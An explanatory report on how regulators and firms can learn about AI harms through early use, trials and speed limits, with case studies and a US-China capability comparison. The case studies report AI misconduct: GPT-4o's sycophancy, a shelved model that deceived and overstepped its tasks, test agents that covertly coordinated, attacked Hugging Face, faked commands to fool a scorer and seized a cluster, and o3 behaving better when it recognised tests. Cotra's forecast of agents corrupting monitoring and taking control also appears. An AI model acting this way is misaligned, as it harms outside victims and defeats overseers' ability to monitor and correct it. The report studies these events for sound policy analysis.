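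Reducing the damage a harmful AI could do makes it less important to find out early whether it is harmful. At a prior of 20% with reversible use, halving the damage from 4 to 2 cuts the learning benefit of full adoption from 0.54 to 0.18. Adoption still becomes slightly more attractive overall, because the expected damage falls too. Gans's examples of such protection include better cybersecurity and a library of historical records with tamper-proof timestamps, which people could use to expose later AI forgeries. A government that has invested heavily in protection has a weaker argument for adopting AI quickly in order to learn.

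### How much a small trial reveals

*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a newspaper-style commentary, recommended more small-scale experiments with AI to find harms early enough to limit them. Gans's own model gives that advice little support. In the model, the chance of finding a harm rises in proportion to use, so a trial covering 1% of uses would have only a 1% chance of finding it. Small trials make sense if their chance of finding a harm is greater than their share of use.

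Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles assume that harms show up in tests. In their model, a developer can release an AI product to everyone at once or first run a beta test with a limited number of users. If *κ* is the number of users needed to be sure of learning something, a test on *n* users produces information with probability (*n*/*κ*)<sup>*α*</sup>, where *α* is less than 1. If *α* is one half and *κ* is the whole population, a test on 1% of people has a 10% chance of producing information. As *α* approaches zero, even a tiny test is almost certain to produce information, which makes beta testing very close to learning in the lab.

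The value of *α* will differ from harm to harm. A few thousand users might be enough to reveal that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice, but they could not reveal what happens to wages when every employer automates the same job, because that harm doesn't exist at a small scale. Cowen's emphasis on selective adoption is most persuasive for harms that a small number of users can reveal.

A trial can also teach people things they can't use later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a single company's decision to adopt AI and distinguishes what the company learns in pilots from what it learns in full production. Lessons from production may apply only to one fragile system, while a pilot can produce tests and working methods that carry over to the next model. The paper is about learning to use AI profitably, but the same distinction applies to harms. When models change every few months,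 a year's experience with an old model may reveal little about the dangers of its successor.

### Why taxes fail when people disagree about the risk

Someone still has to decide how large the trial should be and what happens afterwards. Developers have reason to test products that might hurt their own business, but Guerreiro and colleagues show that developers test too little and release too much because they ignore most of the harm to others. Developers may also sincerely believe the risk is lower than the regulator thinks.

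The usual economic remedy is to charge developers for the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a charge equal to the actual damage works perfectly if everyone agrees about the risk, but fails if developers are more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose a product brings a benefit of 1 per user and would do damage of 4 per user if it were harmful. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 30%, so it expects damage of 1.2 and wants to keep the product off the market. The developer puts the chance at 10%, expects to pay only 0.4, and releases it. Limited liability makes the problem worse, because a company can't pay for damage beyond its means.

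Charging developers in advance for expected harm avoids waiting for damage to appear, but the right charge is higher for more optimistic developers. The regulator can't observe what a developer believes, and if it asked, every developer would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. A tax that took all the revenue could still stop a product that looked harmful after testing. But during testing, a single rate per user leads developers with different beliefs to run tests of different sizes, so in general it can't get all of them to run the right test.

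Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule with two stages:

1. If the product's expected benefits exceed its expected harms to everyone, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it allows a beta test and limits the number of users.
2. After the test, the regulator updates its estimate. It approves full release if expected benefits now exceed expected harms, and orders the developer to withdraw the product if they don't.

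The best size for the test depends on *Λ*, the expected future gain from the information divided by the expected net harm of testing on one more person now, with a weight for how much the future matters. For a population of *N*, the formula is

*n*/*κ* = (*αΛN*/*κ*)<sup>1/(1−*α*)</sup>, up to a maximum of 1.

If *α* is one half and *κ* is the whole population, the test should cover 25% of the population when *Λ* is 1, which gives it a 50% chance of producing information. When *Λ* is one half, the test should cover about 6%, which gives it a 25% chance. The test should shrink quickly as it becomes more dangerous relative to what people could learn.

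The regulator can apply this rule using only its own estimate of the risk, without knowing what developers believe, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and so wants to reach the limit. Many financial regulators already supervise limited trials like this, which are the usual kind of regulatory sandbox. Anthropic ran a voluntary version in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. That makes beta testing by AI companies more credible, but it doesn't show that they would choose large enough safeguards or withdraw a profitable model after a bad result.

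The proof defines what is best by the regulator's beliefs. If the optimistic developer is right, the same rule delays or blocks useful products. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charging developers for actual damage works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce payment. They suggest that the American approach to AI is closer to charging for damage, while the European Union's bans and supervised trials resemble their two-stage rule.

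Guerreiro and colleagues also make a severe assumption about irreversibility. They give the second period no weight, so information has no value and the regulator approves or forbids each product on its first estimate. In Gans's model, early information still helps when use is irreversible, because the planner can protect the uses it has held back. Gans's model fits a school system that can stop a rollout halfway, while Guerreiro and colleagues' fits a release that commits everyone at once, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

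### A speed limit when nobody knows how learning works

Each of these models assumes a particular way of learning, and a regulator may not know which one is right. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, economists at MIT, looked for rules that would hold up even if the regulator were wrong about how companies learn. They judge each rule by its result for society under the least favourable learning process.

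The danger they identify is *weak optimism*, in which a company is confident enough in AI's safety to continue, but not confident enough for society to want it to. In the earlier example, society gains 1 per unit of use if AI is safe and loses 3 if it is harmful, so it should stop once the chance of harm exceeds 25%. A company that counts only half of that loss will continue until the chance exceeds 40%. If a run of years without accidents brings the estimate down to 35% and keeps it there, the company will keep expanding, although society would stop given the same information.

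A constant tax on each further step doesn't reliably prevent this. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the worst case begins with a period in which nobody learns anything. After that, each stage without bad news makes the company just optimistic enough to carry on. This pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because no harm appears until there is a disaster. The resulting losses to society can be unlimited, but a hard limit on development caps them. Below that limit, the best rule adds no charge for each step, so the company stays free to stop when it learns something worrying.

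In their 2026 paper on speed limits, people can learn both by doing and by waiting. The two can depend on each other, since a side effect might appear only after many people have used a technology for a long time. The technology's scale can rise or stay the same but never fall. Scale can stand for either development or deployment, so the result applies to pacing as well as to slow adoption.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far a company can scale up by each date. The regulator adjusts the path of the cap as it learns. It can hold the cap flat after bad news, which amounts to a pause, or let it rise quickly after good news. The company pays nothing while it stays under the cap and faces a prohibitive penalty if it goes over.

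To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would go if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it knows now, while expecting to learn more later. The argument that this gives the best worst-case guarantee has two steps:

- No rule can guarantee society more than the regulator could achieve by direct control, because the company might turn out to know nothing that the regulator doesn't.
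- The cap guarantees at least that much. A company under the cap can depart from the regulator's path only by going slower. It will do so only if it has learned something worrying or sees enough value in waiting for more information. Since society loses at least as much from harm, relative to its gains, as the company does, society also benefits on average when the company slows down.

Any extra knowledge the company has can therefore only improve on the guarantee. If the company that continues until the chance of harm exceeds 40% privately discovers that the chance is 50%, it stops below the cap, which benefits society. If it discovers that the chance is 35%, it continues, but only as far as the regulator would have gone anyway.

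Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that has this guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. This matters because a company that expects the regulator to give in can change its behaviour to influence the next rule. They add that the result still holds if waiting gives people time to reduce the danger, for example through safety research, as well as learn about it.

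A rule designed for the worst case may hold back a company that has excellent private evidence of safety, because the regulator doesn't have that evidence and can't safely take the company's word. The proof behind the guarantee assumes that companies are never more cautious than society and that they can't escape the penalty. The cap also depends on the regulator's own estimate of the risk, so a regulator with little technical expertise will set it too high or too low.

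Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limit for AI should be. They think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. By their reasoning, a record without disasters is weak evidence of safety if the harms are rare and extreme.

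### Two questions for any proposal

Whether early adoption is a good reason to go faster depends on whether people can see the particular harm before wide use and can stop the use if they find it.

An employer can test a hiring tool for discrimination on past applications before relying on it, and can switch it off afterwards. The test should come first, but there is little reason for a long delay after a good result. A developer can also test whether a model might help criminals write malware, but nobody can recall the model's weights once they are published, so it is worth delaying publication even for an imperfect test.

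The case for early use is strongest when a harm appears only in practice and people can still reverse course. A school system that wants to know how AI tutors affect learning could start with some of its schools and keep its old materials and methods in the others. How easily it can go back depends partly on its own choices. For example, dismissing teachers before the trial ends would make going back harder. Gans recommends changing institutions and infrastructure so that AI adoption is easier to undo.

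If a harm appears only in wide use and nobody can then stop that use, whether to proceed depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Expanding use gradually under a cap can be reasonable when the risk is moderate. Learning by doing doesn't help with a harm on the scale of extinction, because the first clear evidence would come too late to use. A regulator would instead need evidence from tests, smaller failures or an understanding of how the model works.

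The same questions apply to a pause in training. Economic Policy describes the case for a pause as a case for learning about the harms during it. Supporters of six months without stronger models should be able to name the tests or safeguards that researchers could finish in that time. Opponents should be able to name the harm that only a stronger model would reveal, and explain how the model's developer would contain it once it appeared.

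## Choosing where to adopt early, and what early use has revealed

Anyone who wants to learn from early use of AI has to decide four things before starting: who will use the system, in which sector, what to measure, and what result would end the trial. The economic models give rough guidance on the first two. Early users should be people who could return to their old methods, in a sector where a mistake harms few people outside the trial. The models help less with measurement, because Gans's planner either notices a harm or doesn't. In practice, people tend to notice what they have decided to measure. A company that hasn't said in advance what would count as a bad result will find it easy to explain one away.

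### A small trial that found a harm

An experiment in a Turkish high school shows how much a modest trial can reveal. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested AI tutoring in mathematics, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the design: a randomised trial in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, spread over four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised without AI. Others used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third group used a version that gave hints but held back the answer. All of them then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results, compared with the students who had no AI:

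| Group | Practice problems solved | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Hints-only tutor | 127% more | No difference |

Practice scores alone would have made the standard chatbot look like a success. The researchers found the harm only because they kept a comparison group and tested everyone without the AI afterwards. The paper's earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students used the chatbot as a "crutch" and so learned less. The hints-only design largely removed the harm but didn't raise test scores, so a school would need some other reason to buy it.

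The trial's thousand students are a tiny share of those who use chatbots for schoolwork. It therefore fits Guerreiro and colleagues' model of beta tests better than Gans's model, in which the chance of finding a harm rises in proportion to use. But four sessions can't show what years of AI tutoring do to a student.

### A harm that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released a harmful update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, despite testing it first. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this signal helped weaken another that had kept sycophancy in check.

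OpenAI's automated tests of the GPT‑4o update generally looked good before the launch, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The rollout ended on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

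OpenAI concluded that its tests won't catch everything and that real use helps it spot subtle problems. That is true, but finding this problem didn't require 500 million users. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before the launch, and it added such tests to its release process afterwards. The small trial failed because it measured whether users approved of the model, and a sycophantic model is very good at winning approval. A larger trial with the same measure would probably have failed too.

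OpenAI could withdraw the model quickly because it ran the model on its own servers, still had the old version and watched closely after the launch. But it could not take back any bad advice people had already acted on.

### Finding a problem before release

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also promised that deceptive behaviour would block future launches. It said it had previously used its tests for deception mainly to track progress. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of deception. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

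This is a success for lab learning, though it had a commercial cost. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was due in October and that its main expected improvement was in handling tasks without human help. An AI that oversteps its instructions does the most damage in that setting, so selling the model first and learning from customers would have been a poor substitute for testing. However, the public evidence comes from OpenAI itself, and it doesn't show how often the same tests would miss a model that should be stopped.

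### When the test itself does the damage

The victims of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in a test. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than it gives its public products. OpenAI intended the agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, to have no internet access or contact with each other. METR (2026), investigating with the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 of them had set up communication on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took limited private data.

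In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, explains that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how to fool an automated scorer. Early accounts suggested that they were mainly after the answers, but they had already worked out a way to get the answer to any task. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. The scorer that OpenAI used made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

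OpenAI missed several chances to stop it. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to clear the message board, and resumed the tests without understanding what the board had been for. By 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but the investigation that traced it to OpenAI's own agents didn't start until an alert at OpenAI on 19 July. OpenAI had a monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

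Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood examined only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the following week, when agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster, therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

Internal testing can harm outsiders, so an internal test of a strong model needs the same safeguards as a public trial, including a rule for ending it. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule, under which staff should pause the activity when its monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

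### Giving a dangerous model to defenders first

Selective access is the closest thing in practice to Cowen's selective adoption. Anthropic tried it with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic set out the terms in April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It would not release the model generally, but launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase could use it for defence, as could more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

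The aim was to let defenders fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which gave defenders roughly that long to fix the flaws.

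The partners soon found more flaws than people could fix. In its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic counted over 10,000 serious ones. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using an older Anthropic model. Fixes came much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. In October Anthropic said at least 129,000 verified flaws had been found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

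Critics doubt that these discoveries have made software much safer. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports on an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Garrity counted 5,276 flaws in Anthropic's public register in November, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports. Anthropic had marked 217 of them (about 4%) as fixed, only 15 since September. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, checked 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and objects that Anthropic won't release the details.

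But the register covers only open-source software. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it leaves out anything Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly fixes in its own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the register's total of 217. That total is therefore a poor measure of what the project achieved, though it does suggest that the benefit was smallest where volunteers had to do the repairs. Choosing skilled partners made early use more productive, but it also made the results a weaker guide to how everyone else would do.

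Restricting access also did not fully contain the model. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview in April, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had not used it for cyberattacks.

In October Anthropic replaced the single group of partners with three tiers of vetted access. The Hacker News describes a test of the tiers on 50 cyber tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. Without vetting, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. In the tier for defensive work, which is open to individual researchers according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, the safeguards blocked 46. In the next tier, for people with permission to test systems by attacking them, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. At that level, safety depends largely on whether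 Anthropic has chosen the right people. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises a related concern that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools.

### Supervised trials in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act gives public authorities a role in such trials through its regulatory sandboxes. A developer agrees on a plan with a national authority, tests its system under supervision, and then receives a report it can use to show compliance. If the developer follows the plan in good faith, the authority won't fine it for breaking the Act, but the developer remains liable for harm to others. The authority can stop a trial that reveals serious risks the developer can't reduce.

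The Act also lets developers of many high-risk systems test them in real conditions outside a sandbox. These tests normally last no more than six months and can be extended once by the same length. Participants must usually give informed consent and can leave at any time, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions are better suited to dealing with harms that appear quickly in a small group than with slow ones, such as a gradual loss of skills among doctors who rely on AI diagnosis.

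Europe has been slow to set up the sandboxes. The Act required every member state to have at least one running by 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to move that deadline to 2 August 2027.

### How hard it is to take a model back

OpenAI reversed its sycophantic update within days, but removing GPT-4o took much longer. The company first removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day by then, and some of them protested again.

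OpenAI controlled the servers during both the rollback and the failed retirement, so nothing technical had changed, but by August people had spent more than a year with the model. The GPT-4o episodes suggest that a technology can become harder to withdraw the longer people use it, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman treat irreversibility as fixed. If so, early review dates are more useful than late ones. The episodes also suggest that a small, committed group can delay a withdrawal, although OpenAI wanted to replace a popular product, and no regulator had found it dangerous. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 shows that a company can withdraw even a leading model quickly when a government insists.

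In the Turkish experiment, students who lost access to the standard chatbot did worse than students who had never had it, so withdrawing AI doesn't always undo the effects of using it. The same might happen in a hospital that let its staff stop practising a skill, so a trial there should also measure how well staff work without AI.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a weakness of lab learning that the economic models leave out. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from users, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, and further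 experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

A safety test is less informative if harmful models can recognise it and behave well. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being harmful, and a test catches 80% of harmful models and never fails a safe one. A clean result then lowers the chance of harm to about 5%. If half of the harmful models that the test would have caught recognise it and behave well, the test catches only 40%, and a clean result lowers the chance to only 13%. Repeating the same test wouldn't help, because the same models would pass again.

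The Hugging Face agents went further and tried to deceive the automated scorer. Cotra writes that about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied contained faked commands, where an agent appeared to run one command while running another. People investigating an incident would also read these transcripts. The fakes the investigators found were fairly obvious, but more thorough ones would be harder to detect.

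This strengthens Cowen's first objection, because it makes early use more valuable relative to tests. But early use isn't a complete remedy, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test might also behave well during a closely watched trial, and then behave differently once supervision relaxes.

### How far the argument for early use reaches

The cases support wide, well-monitored use of existing models more than they support training stronger ones sooner, because a pause in training would not have prevented any of the work involved. Bastani and colleagues learned about tutoring by using GPT-4, which was already on sale. Project Glasswing was short of people to check and repair software, so a stronger model would mainly have added to the backlog. Within three weeks of Anthropic releasing a security tool in spring 2026, companies had patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude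 Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. They managed this largely because they were repairing their own code.

Stronger models reveal new kinds of failure. Before July 2026, nobody had publicly documented hundreds of AI agents cooperating to attack another company, and weaker models might never have done it. That is a reason to study each new model carefully, which is harder to do at speed. OpenAI had signs of trouble in late May but did not understand them until July. It kept learning while it slowed down. During the training pause that followed the break-in, it moved staff to security and safety work and ran smaller experiments while keeping its largest planned run on hold.

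Early use teaches nothing in time if the first clear sign of danger is a catastrophe, but its defenders can reply that smaller failures usually come before disasters, so a society that uses AI widely will get warnings. The aftermath of the break-in is good evidence for this view. The damage was limited, investigators could read the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI accepted significant costs and delays in response. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log all incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, including what motives drove the agents and how training produced those motives.

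Small failures are useful warnings when they share a cause with a larger failure, when somebody notices them, and when there is time to fix the cause before stronger models arrive. Cotra doubts that these conditions will continue to hold. Six months before the break-in, the typical known case of AI cheating was a single agent editing the tests it had to pass. Cotra thinks that after another jump of that size, agents could be motivated to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that they will probably be capable of this within six months. They might then corrupt the company's monitoring and its later models, and eventually take control.

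That forecast extrapolates from one jump, and agents may not do everything they are able to do. Some refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding its public product could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold in the same kind of test. But Cotra's reason for expecting fewer clear warnings doesn't depend on the six-month date. The July agents were trying to fool a scorer and made little effort to hide from people. They also attacked an outside company, which disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. If agents stayed inside their developer's systems, there would be no outside victim to report the intrusion.

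## Measuring the rival: its distance, its safety practices and its values

A country that slows down to fix its mistakes gains less from the delay if a rival builds the stronger model anyway. Cowen's second objection is that such a rival may exist. It combines three factual claims, each of which needs its own evidence: the rival is close enough to take the lead, it is less careful, and its government has worse values. Most of the literature treats the United States as the leader and China as the rival, but the same claims can be made about any two competitors, and an official in Beijing could test them on the United States.

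### How far behind China is

Researchers usually measure the gap by finding how long ago an American model reached a Chinese model's score. The commentator scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The forward-looking gap, which is the lead in the strict sense, is the time China would need to reach today's American level. It is harder to estimate because it depends on talent, future chips and how much AI speeds up its own development.

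Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one Capabilities Index. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. The gap for any single model is uncertain by several months because its score has a margin of error. DeepSeek-V3.2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2025, scored 144.6, about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini, which was then seven and a half months old. At the bottom of the margin, it matches OpenAI's o3-mini, then ten months old, and at the top it almost matches xAI's Grok 4, then not quite five months old.

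The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs its own tests. In May, CAISI (2026), as it is known, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>difficulty − ability</sup>).

CAISI estimated these abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving five subject areas equal weight. It then compared the Chinese models with the American trend over time. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

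The estimate depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked level with American models only two months old. CAISI fixed its list before it saw any results and included private tests, which developers can't train on. V4 matched GPT-5.5 at 96% on a set of high school math competition problems, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private test of translating software from one programming language to another. DeepSeek concedes a longer lag in its technical paper, of three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

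A small gap in test scores can hide a long gap in time. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as saying the gap has "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March. Converting that percentage into months would require knowing how hard the tests were.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, then six months old, and on cyber tasks about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 scored within about two points of each other on every test they shared outside cybersecurity, and the July results leave out the abstract reasoning test on which V4 had done badly. The assessment therefore doesn't show that China gained two months between spring and summer.

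The best-known estimate of the forward-looking gap comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan reports that the Project thinks the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if progress at the frontier stopped. Both figures are judgments rather than measurements. Catching up could plausibly take longer than the backward-looking gap suggests, because American labs covered the same distance with far more computing power than Chinese labs have, and because a follower progresses more slowly once the leader stops producing new models to learn from.

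| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks only | About 4 months |
| DeepSeek, as reported by CFR | DeepSeek V4 | 3 to 6 months |
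| AI Futures Project, as reported by Gan | Leading country and closest rival | 4 to 8 months, or about 12 to catch up if the frontier halts |

### Released models, internal models and computing power

Most of these estimates compare publicly available models, but leading labs also have models they haven't released publicly. CAISI's July tests included one of these, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. GPT-5.5 was the strongest publicly available model in that comparison, so leaving out Mythos Preview would have reduced the measured American lead from 36 percentage points to 20.

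The internal gap differs from the public one when American and Chinese labs hold their models back for different lengths of time. If American labs wait three months longer than Chinese labs do, a public gap of seven months means an internal gap of ten. Government delays to American releases, like those of 2026, also make the public gap smaller without slowing the labs' research.

The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap in models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch bases the estimate on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and data on chips. The site is one of China's largest but has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

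Even that comparison may make Huawei look stronger than it is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that an "H100-equivalent" is a chip's peak number of operations per second divided by the H100's. The unit doesn't account for software, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented.

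Horinger is still large enough to train a model like the best American ones of 2025. Epoch's speculative estimate is that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. At 40% of that speed, the whole site could finish a training run of that size in about 24 days. A lab can also come close to GPT-5 with much less computing. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about a sixteenth as much, and it scored 145 on the Capabilities Index to GPT-5's 150.

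A chip shortage harms the work around the final training run more than the run itself. That work includes testing new ideas, serving customers and preparing the next, larger model, so the shortage may affect released models only after a delay. Epoch expects the Horinger site to grow by 74% in a little over a year, reaching 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Gan notes that the computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. A single site may grow more slowly than a whole country's supply, but a Chinese lab growing at Horinger's pace would fall steadily further behind in computing power.

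### What chip controls and limits on copying change

American policy tries to widen the lead by limiting the chips that Chinese labs can buy, the computing power they can rent abroad and the models they can copy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, makes the fullest case for these limits. It cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

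Memory is one reason Huawei can't easily catch up. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from almost three times to nine times. Multiplying the two 2028 ratios suggests that Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia that year.

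Exports could change this quickly. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so those chips would match the peak speed of about 37 sites the size of Horinger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that the US government has already allowed some H200 shipments under conditions.

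Until recently Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips abroad, because the controls covered chip sales but not remote access. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in data centres in Southeast Asia. Since November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects this to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

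A lab's newest model is on average three months old if the lab releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. If each new model were equally far behind the frontier at release, the longer interval alone would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag. But the forecast comes from unnamed sources and concerns a rule that was then a week old.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American companies and systematically collect their models' answers. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's tighter blocks on distillation, together with the new chip rule, are delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

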